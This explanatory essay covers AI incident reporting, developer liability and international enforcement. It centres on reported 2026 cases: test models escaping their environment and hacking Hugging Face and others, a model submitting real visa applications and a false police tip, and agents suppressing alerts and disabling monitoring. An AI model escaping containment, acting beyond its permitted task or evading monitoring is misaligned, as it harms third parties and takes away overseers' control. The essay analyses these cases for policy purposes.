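In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted visa applications to the US government. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form didn't load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department didn't process any of them.

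The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

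A month later the task force tried leniency. At a meeting on 12 November, it urged federal agencies to go easier on companies that report cybersecurity incidents, for at least 12 months. Accounts differ on which companies would benefit:

- An unnamed official quoted in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, said the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. The official said the old standards for regulatory action could discourage companies from sharing information.
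- Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a think tank's newsletter, describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks if they report voluntarily and in good faith.
- An administration statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) refers to providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. It mentions reporting standards for AI developers separately.

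Forgiving a bank that reports an attack affects developers' incentives very differently from forgiving the developer. If the bank can report without fear of a fine, it may help investigators identify the model that carried out the attack, which raises q for the developer. Forgiving the developer reduces the penalty it faces.

Suppose a developer's model has caused an incident that no outsider knows about. Reporting it would cost the developer $100m in lost trust and a $50m fine. If the developer hides it, there is a 30% chance of discovery, which would cost $300m in lost trust and a $100m fine. Hiding the incident therefore costs $120m on average, against $150m for reporting it, so the developer hides it.

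If regulators waive the fine for companies that report, the developer will report its incidents. But each incident will then cost it $100m instead of $120m, so it will have slightly less reason to prevent them. If regulators instead raise the fine for concealment above $200m, the developer will still report, and each incident will cost it $150m. A credible penalty for hiding incidents is therefore better for prevention than leniency, but the October demand didn't include one.

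Agencies can waive their own fines, but they generally can't cancel a victim's claim under state law. A developer that fears a lawsuit may therefore stay silent even if regulators promise leniency, especially if plaintiffs can use its report as evidence. The Express Tribune reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

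The administration has continued the lenient approach. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo dated 7 December that requires agencies to encourage voluntary reports and propose ways to reduce the liability those reports can create. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* argues against reducing liability while AI is making data security worse, though it addresses a separate Senate proposal that would protect large technology companies.

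### What aviation protects

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread safety warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons.

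A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The Federal Aviation Administration can still record the violation and use evidence from other sources, and injured passengers can still sue. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years.

Trout and colleagues recommend a similar database of anonymous AI reports at NIST, the US standards agency, together with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. This division makes sense because a developer that has already hurt many people shouldn't escape the consequences just by reporting the harm, and other developers could learn from near misses that would otherwise stay secret.

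Confidential reports would make accidents less likely. If four competitors had the fault in the near-miss example and learned from a report how to halve its 1% risk, expected harm to the public would fall by up to $600m. The reports wouldn't help customers punish careless developers, because customers wouldn't know whom to blame.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a detailed account of an unusual incident could identify the developer even without naming it. NASA can publish a useful report about a misunderstood landing instruction without revealing the pilot, but a report about an AI agent may have to leave out the technical details that other developers need.

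## What did the attack on Hugging Face cost OpenAI?

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face hadn't bought the models or agreed to the test, so this is the clearest case so far of an AI developer harming a third party. OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that its models carried out the attack, so nobody has to prove who did it.

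Several facts that would matter in court are also settled. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products. It discovered its own role on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI also conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). No court has yet decided whether any of this broke the law.

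### Why Hugging Face didn't sue

Within a week of OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents had done, so that all researchers could study them. He also asked for $100m of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defences against such attacks. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

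On 31 July, a CNN interviewer asked Delangue whether he might take legal action if OpenAI refused. "We don't want to," he replied (Novak 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He said Hugging Face had about 200 employees and lacked the legal resources and the will to fight in court. He still called the attack a crime, and his company had reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

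OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, and Delangue said it had been a good partner before the attack. Hugging Face might have struggled in court anyway, since American negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses.

On 3 September, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9bn, according to ABC11's *Nvidia is buying AI startup that was hacked by OpenAI models* (2026). Nvidia can easily afford a lawsuit against OpenAI, but OpenAI reportedly runs mostly on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. The price also makes it hard to argue that the attack ruined Hugging Face's business, although nobody knows what the company would have been worth without the attack.

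Most proposals to raise h, the chance that a developer has to pay after an accident, would help victims prove their case. Hugging Face knew who had attacked it and had a public admission, but it still didn't sue. Changing from negligence to strict liability does little for a victim that would rather stay on good terms with the developer than win a judgment against it.

Hugging Face got part of what it had asked for. OpenAI investigated the attack with it and published a 37-page report on 26 August. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. The two groups published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. Other researchers didn't get the full records, and OpenAI's report had less technical evidence than Hugging Face's own. The two companies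 don't seem to have reached an agreement on the $100m of computing power.

### The cost of finding out what happened

By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million GPU hours on its investigation. Its own models, running on these chips, were searching more than 7 billion log entries. Three experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued this computing at $4m to $15m, depending on the chips, and Forlini considers $7m a safe guess. OpenAI may not have paid anything extra, since it could have taken the computing power from its existing research budget.

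The attack led OpenAI to forgo some research. One of its security engineers told a conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the unreleased model that had led the attack and of models derived from it.

The delay may have cost more than the investigation. In the base case, a month's head start is worth $150m, so losing four days would cost $20m, more than the highest estimate for the computing. But OpenAI still launched a new leading model, GPT-6 Astra, by early September (Nusca, 2026, *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra*), about six weeks after its admission. It might have launched the model sooner without the attack, but the slowdown clearly didn't stop it from competing.

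### From a letter to a lawsuit

State officials did not have to wait for Hugging Face before acting. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack and of any earlier break-ins, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop all tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that the tests would be run safely. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and privacy laws, but did not accuse it of doing so.

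Three weeks later, Alabama ordered OpenAI to hand over documents as part of an inquiry into whether the company had broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

A small non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law. LASST also cites AB 316, the state law that stops companies from blaming an AI's independent actions. It wants a court order against further unauthorized access and is not seeking damages. It argues that it has a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

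California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a much more threatening suit on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety and of developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this conduct puts the public and critical infrastructure at risk and is therefore a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the community as a whole. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, and Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, report that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI:

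- change its practices;
- give up any profits it made from the risky conduct;
- repay people and organisations that lost money;
- pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation.

According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

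OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to its published report, the independent review and its new safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

Courts normally award damages only when an injured person sues, and the public nuisance claim could fill that gap. If the court accepts the claim, a state could act against a dangerous way of testing models before anyone suffers a serious injury. The court could also order repayment to victims who, like Hugging Face, never sued.

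As in Florida's suit, the size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted losses of control, eighty of them would cost OpenAI $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions that Hugging Face recorded during the attack, the penalty would be more than $42m. If it counted misled customers, a million of them would bring the penalty to $2.5bn.

Making developers give up the profits from careless testing would reduce the reward for racing. Suppose a court always took back the base case's $200m gain when the conduct became known. The expected loss would rise by $40m to $170m, still too little to deter the developer. But the chance of discovery needed for deterrence would fall from 0.375 to 0.25. The hard part would be working out how much of OpenAI's profit came from careless testing, particularly of models it never sold.

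### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why OpenAI didn't have to report this attack. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the break-in did neither. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

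The second reason is debatable. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill and didn't ask the models to evade its monitoring, so that exception might not apply. But the state would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

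A report under SB 53 would have gone to the governor's emergency office, not to the public. OpenAI published its admission a day after finding evidence of its role, much faster than the law would have required. By then it had little choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

Other victims may be less able to detect an intruder. The LASST complaint lists further break-ins by OpenAI's agents, at the software library RubyGems and on Australian government websites, which came to light only after July. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that models had escaped. Their competitors may have had no such incidents or kept quiet about them.

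The White House's disclosure order followed on 9 October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the incidents at Anthropic included the visa applications and a false tip about a murder that a model sent to the Philadelphia police. The AI task force told developers, "This notification and remediation process is not optional."

This order has no harm threshold and no exception for tests, so it would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But it sets no penalty for failing to report, so a developer that fears legal action in California may worry more about what a report would reveal than about how the White House would respond to not getting one.

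### Did customers, staff or investors react?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have faced a boycott in July like the one over its Pentagon deal, although the attack was a real failure that harmed Hugging Face. No published figures show that OpenAI lost users or business customers because of the attack. This fits the pattern from older industries, in which customers punish companies that cheat them but largely overlook harm to strangers.

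People in the industry reacted more strongly. Within days, executives at other AI companies were demanding details, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI promised a public technical report. The day before that promise, its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions at a press event. Many people praised OpenAI's candour when it described the attack publicly, so the disclosure may have repaired some of the damage.

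Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI tools, but they refused because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then used an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese competitor of OpenAI. Z.ai ranks well below OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so the business that a careless developer loses doesn't necessarily go to a safer one.

There is little evidence about how the attack affected OpenAI's staff. A former employee told Forlini that friends still at OpenAI had become unwilling to talk about the attack. Kahn mentions a controversy in October over researchers OpenAI had fired, but nothing public shows that people left because of the attack.

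Investors could still impose the largest cost. OpenAI had no public share price when the news broke in July, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the attack to affect their price. If the attack lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, its owners would lose about $8.5bn, based on the valuation in Florida's complaint. Anthropic's share sale suggests that investors aren't easily deterred, since it raised a record sum less than six weeks after the company disclosed the visa applications and the false murder tip.

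### One company's failure or the industry's?

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records, and by the end of July it had found three cases in which its models had also broken into outside systems. This made it harder for customers to punish OpenAI by leaving, because they could no longer assume that Anthropic, the best-known alternative, was safer.

How much blame OpenAI deserves depends partly on the cause. Delangue called the break-in the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, which suggests that the whole industry faces a new danger. Some security researchers instead blamed human error in setting up OpenAI's test environment. If they are right, a more careful competitor might have avoided the attack. OpenAI's reply to California uses the shared-danger explanation as a defence, much as a company accused of negligence might argue that its competitors were no more careful.

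Law enforcement has mostly treated the attack as OpenAI's failure. The 15 attorneys general wrote only to OpenAI, and California and LASST sued only OpenAI. The White House order, by contrast, applies to all developers, as would strict liability, and Kahn links growing support for strict liability to the run of incidents. He also cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic executives were privately preparing for a public backlash against AI after a future disaster. They seem to expect the industry to share the blame for a catastrophe, even if lawsuits target one company at a time.

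### Adding up the bill

| Consequence | Main pressure | Cost known by early December |
|---|---|---|
| **Investigation** | Reputation and the risk of lawsuits | $4m to $15m of computing |
| **Slower research and a halted model** | Reputation and fear of another attack | Not public |
| **Hugging Face's two requests** | Reputation | Partial disclosure, no known payment |
| **Damages to Hugging Face** | Liability | None, because it didn't sue |
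| **LASST's suit** | Liability | Legal fees |
| **California's suit** | Liability and official pressure | Legal fees so far; the court hasn't ruled |
| **States' letter, Alabama's inquiry and White House order** | Official pressure | Legal fees and staff time |

*What the attack has cost OpenAI. The sorting by type of pressure is approximate.*

The only cost with a public estimate, $15m, is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. It equals 0.4% of OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7bn, or a day and a half of sales, and the company has grown a lot since then. If the 50 million subscribers it had in early 2026 each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $15m in about 11 hours and Hugging Face's $100m in three days.

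Including legal fees and lost research time would raise the total, perhaps several times over. OpenAI has so far paid no known damages or fines for the attack, though that could change if California wins. For now, a developer deciding how much to spend on containing its test models would see from this case that an attack on third parties, if it does limited damage, leads to small legal costs and commercial losses that are not much larger.

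### What made OpenAI change?

OpenAI nevertheless changed its conduct. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July, shut down the family of models involved by 23 July and halted further training two days later. The attorneys general didn't write until August, and the lawsuits came after that. OpenAI therefore made the first changes because it had discovered the attack and knew the public would hear of it. Fear of legal trouble may have played a part from the beginning, since a person who hacked a company this way could go to prison.

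OpenAI then promised more lasting changes. It is restricting its research systems' access to the internet and extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. These are OpenAI's own descriptions, and outsiders can't easily check how well the system works.

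According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It was already monitoring its internal coding agents this way, but paid less attention to the research systems where the danger arose. Courts generally don't treat a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, but OpenAI's account suggests that neither its reputation nor the threat of liability had given it enough reason to monitor those systems sooner.

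The changes haven't removed the danger. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Bonta cites this in his complaint.

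## Can reputation or liability bind nations?

California can sue OpenAI without the company's consent, but no foreign government can sue the United States without its consent. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into Australian government websites. Australia could ask the United States to pay for any damage, but no court could force the United States to pay. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides accept its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general.

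There are also fewer competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but assumes that the main racers are the United States and China. A government that loses trust in one of them may have only the other to turn to.

Security can also matter more to a state than trade. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, although this costs American companies sales. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the idea that racing without safety rules makes a country more secure, but a government that accepts this idea will still race. The race advantage in the compliance condition can therefore be much larger for a state than for a company, while courts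 add almost nothing to the state's expected penalty.

### How dangerous is a race between two states?

In Armstrong's race model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted it to two states and added luck. The first state's chance of winning is

**exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))**

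Each k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a lead matters. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. In a more decisive race, a state gains more by cutting safety, so the risk of disaster is usually higher.

The atomic bomb is one example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast when a bomb would be ready. It then spent heavily and put speed ahead of safety.

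Openness about capabilities made the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on how much luck affects who wins. In one of their examples, public knowledge is riskier than secrecy only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. In a less decisive race, openness mainly lets states that are far apart in capability discover the gap and compete less.

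| Case | What rivals knew | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-range missiles, 1950s** | Little | Believed large | The United States rushed |
| **Space Race** | The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik | Small | The United States rushed |
| **South Africa's nuclear weapons** | Little | Small | No race |
| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Who had weapons | Large | Most states held back |

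*Historical cases from Emery-Xu and colleagues.*

In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles and the United States had 40. Four cases chosen with hindsight can't prove the model right, but this one shows how a bluff can speed up a race that accurate information might have slowed.

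Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Suppose both states have a powerful system with a 20% chance of causing a disaster. They consider this too dangerous, so they use a weaker system with a 5% risk. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 15%, and both states deploy it. Although the technology is safer, each state now takes three times the risk it took before. The research would have made the world safer only if it had reduced the powerful system's risk below 5%, or if the states had already been using that system.

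States that are very hostile to each other are more likely to be using their most dangerous systems already. A safety improvement is then more likely to reduce overall risk, which is a reason to share safety research even with an enemy. Between more cautious rivals, it may be better to wait to share research until a fix is nearly complete.

Hostility also determines whether a close race is safer. If hostility is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state waits, and catching up would increase the danger. If hostility is high and the trailing state is capable enough to win by gambling, it deploys early, and catching up would reduce the danger. So helping a country catch up could make a race safer or more dangerous.

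### What does a state lose by breaking its word?

Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that states keep costly promises because others will then trust them in later negotiations and offer them more. Suppose other governments expect a trusted state to keep a treaty if doing so costs less than $10bn, and a distrusted state to keep it only if the cost is below $2bn. If keeping the treaty costs $5bn, a trusted state that breaks it surprises other governments and loses their trust, while a distrusted state that keeps it gains trust.

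Suppose keeping a treaty between two states would cost so much, say $500bn, that everyone expects both to break it. Neither would then lose any reputation by doing so. An agreement to give up a decisive lead in AI might be like this. Reputation could help to enforce less demanding promises, such as reporting accidents or sharing test results, but not a pause that a government thinks would make it lose the race. A state also doesn't gain trust by promising to do what it would have done anyway.

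*Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) had already objected that a state has several reputations. The United States paid its bills to NATO while behind on its dues to the United Nations, and officials at each organisation cared only about payments to their own. NATO allies fought together against Yugoslavia while quarrelling over the banana trade. Breaking a treaty therefore damages trust only in the state's agreements that face similar pressures and that it values no more highly than the treaty it broke.

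By this argument, a country that broke an AI agreement could still find partners for a climate treaty. Downs and Jones expect reputation to work best in trade and security and worst in environmental protection and human rights. An AI agreement would thus have more force if governments treated it as arms control rather than as a shared environmental problem. Small countries would get less protection, because a superpower that breaks a promise to one of them gives its major allies little reason to worry.

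Guzman replies that a reputation divided by issue is still an incentive, since a state with a good reputation in trade has good reason to protect it there. AI agreements are too new for any state to have much of a record of keeping them. Downs and Jones expect governments to test new partners with modest agreements first, an approach that would also suit AI.

Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, also considers changes of government a serious weakness in Guzman's theory. Suppose that breaking a treaty would cost a country $10bn in lost cooperation every year, starting next year. At 5% interest, the present value of that loss is $200bn. A government that expects to leave office in two years and cares only about its own term would count about $19bn of it. Other countries may also blame the government instead of the nation, in which case its successor can repair the damage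 quickly.

Brewster's second objection concerns treaties that protect everyone. If a country breaks a climate agreement, the other members gain nothing by expelling it, because they need it to cut its emissions. If the United States or China broke an AI safety agreement, expulsion would likewise free that country's developers from the agreed rules. Other states would have to punish it in some other way, perhaps through trade, but many of them depend on trade with both countries.

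However, a state that breaks a treaty may suffer more from its rivals' reactions than from exclusion from later treaties. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that breaking a security commitment signals a threatening lack of restraint. If a country secretly built an AI weapon that it had promised not to build, its rivals might rearm or cut off supplies. They could do so within months, so even a government near the end of its term would have reason to fear them. But if they responded by speeding up their own AI programmes, the punishment would make everyone less safe.

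### When must a state pay for harm abroad?

The best-known case on cross-border pollution began when fumes from a metal smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and trees in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States brought its claim against Canada, which agreed to pay $350,000, according to EBSCO's *Arbitration Affirms National Responsibility for Pollution*. In 1935 the two governments also agreed to let a tribunal settle the rest of the dispute.

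The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains the tribunal's decisions. In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States another $78,000. In 1941 it ruled that no state may let anyone use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another country, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. It also limited how the smelter could operate.

Lawyers now generally describe this as a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent activities on its territory from causing serious harm abroad. It resembles the duty of care in negligence law, but it falls on the government instead of the company. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law imposes a similar duty and that this duty covers threats to life from AI. The argument relies partly on an opinion by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about environmental damage.

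If a model escaped from an American laboratory and shut down hospitals in France, France would have to show that the United States had failed to take reasonable steps. France could point to the lack of a federal requirement to test the model, but the United States could reply that no international standard requires such tests. France would also need American consent before any tribunal could hear its claim. The break-ins at Australian websites might not count as serious harm.

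### The satellite that fell on Canada

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is stricter. A country that launches a satellite is "absolutely liable" for any damage the satellite does on the ground, however careful the launch was.

On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), which Japan's space agency, JAXA, publishes online, includes Canada's full claim. Nearly all the recovered pieces were radioactive, and some were dangerous enough to kill. Canada spent almost C$14m on the search and clean-up.

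Canada asked the Soviet Union for C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall*, an analysis of the claim, explains that Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and asked for no interest. In April 1981, after three rounds of talks, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3m, about half the claim and a fifth of the total cost, without expressly accepting liability. A Canadian spokesman told UPI (1981) that it was "the best deal we could get."

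Canada could have asked for a claims commission, which the convention allows when diplomacy fails, as ECOLEX's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* notes. But the commission's decision is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be. Canada had to bargain even though liability was absolute and there was no doubt about who was responsible. Still, the Soviet Union did pay, although no court could have forced it to.

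### Making the operator pay

Two nuclear conventions, signed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, make the operator of a nuclear plant, rather than the state, strictly liable for accidents. Victims can claim only from the operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, but governments may cap what it owes. Victims normally sue in the country where the accident happened, and courts in other member countries must recognise the judgment.

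These conventions solve part of the Cosmos problem, because foreign victims can go to court without waiting for two governments to negotiate. But the conventions bind only the countries that join. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to the other countries where the fallout landed. China has still not joined any nuclear liability convention.

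States had several reasons to accept these rules. The preamble to the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* mentions prompt payment to victims and closer cooperation in space. The rules were also unlikely to cost states much, because few countries launched satellites and debris rarely hits anything valuable. Any country that might have to pay could also be a victim. Investigators could usually tell whose satellite had fallen, as with Cosmos 954, where one piece had Russian lettering on it.

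The nuclear conventions gave neighbouring countries compensation without requiring them to prove fault, protected suppliers from lawsuits, and limited the losses of operators and their insurers, so governments that wanted nuclear power had good reason to agree.

AI developers might similarly accept strict liability in exchange for a cap on it. The other reasons apply less well to AI. A reactor stays in one place, while people can run a model in every country at once, so it's unclear whose courts should hear the claims. An attacker may leave no evidence of which model they used. The two leading countries would also expect to pay for many more accidents than other countries would. And a government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power has more to lose by slowing its developers than it had by agreeing to pay for damage from fallen satellites.

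### Proposals for AI

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers how countries could compensate people for AI accidents that cross borders. The options include strict liability, making one company in the supply chain responsible, and a fund that several countries or companies pay into. Tran doesn't propose a particular treaty because the political obstacles are so large. One is that taxpayers might have to back the fund. They may be willing to do this for vaccines, which protect the public, but less willing for private AI companies.

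The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding rules only for extreme dangers that cross borders, such as a loss of control over advanced AI or its use in biological attacks. Countries would set their own rules for everything else. Its model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure could endanger the whole system. A liability rule could be part of such an agreement.

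ICT4Peace thinks most countries will join only if they get access to advanced AI in return. Access would help with Brewster's second objection, because members could withhold it from a country that broke the rules while still holding that country to its duties. This would put pressure on countries that import AI, but little on the United States or China.

Stafford and Trager study a similar exchange in *The IAEA Solution*. The lagging country agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each keeps its promise because it gains more from the exchange than from racing. When the prize for winning is large, the exchange works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large, so it may not suit two countries that are nearly level.

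Governments were not close to such an agreement in 2026. In May, members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, updated a voluntary system under which companies report how they manage AI risks. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the G7's leaders then adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the system. Since they did not promote even voluntary reporting, their governments are unlikely to accept compulsory payments soon.

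### If only some countries make developers pay

A country can still impose strict liability alone, but developers may then leave. Whether leaving benefits them depends on whom the law covers. Suppose that strict liability would cost a developer $100m a year in a country where it earns $1bn a year. If the law covers only companies based there, the developer can move its headquarters abroad, keep its customers and save the $100m. If the law covers everyone who sells there, moving saves nothing, and the developer can avoid liability only by giving up the $1bn. It would probably stop selling in a small country where it faced the same cost but earned only $50m.

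The EU's new product liability directive covers sellers from anywhere. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. Oil shipping suggests that this approach can work. In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the United States began requiring tankers from every country to prove that they could pay for a spill before they used its ports. Some owners threatened to stay away, but oil shipments continued.

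A large market's rules can also protect people elsewhere. If European law leads a developer to test a model thoroughly, people in Brazil benefit when it sells the same model there. But European victims can claim only for their own losses. If a fifth of the base case's $30bn of harm fell on Europe, and victims could make the developer pay 80% of the time, its expected liability there would be $48m. Adding $80m of lost reputation brings the total to $128m, well short of the $200m the developer gains by skipping its tests. If every country had the same rule, the total would be $160m, and the developer's limited assets would be the main reason it still fell short.

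The three largest powers are not moving towards a common rule. The EU has strengthened product liability, Congress is still debating its own rules, and China relies mainly on checks before release, so a developer can face three different penalties for the same mistake.

Market access gives a country the least power over open models. A foreign developer that gives its model away may have no sales or property in the country where the model does harm. In 2024 Meta decided to withhold open image-processing models from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It was mainly concerned about privacy rules, but the decision shows how easily a company can withhold a free product. The EU's directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

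Victims may still be able to sue a local business that uses the model. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients have a clearer claim against the local company than against the American developer. That risk gives the local company a reason to choose a safer model.

If a criminal downloads the same model and uses it in an attack, the victims have nobody worth suing. Their government could complain that the developer's home country should have prevented the release, but it would need strong evidence that the release was unreasonable, and the home country would have to consent to a hearing. A country that fears such attacks can do more by strengthening its defences than by waiting for compensation.
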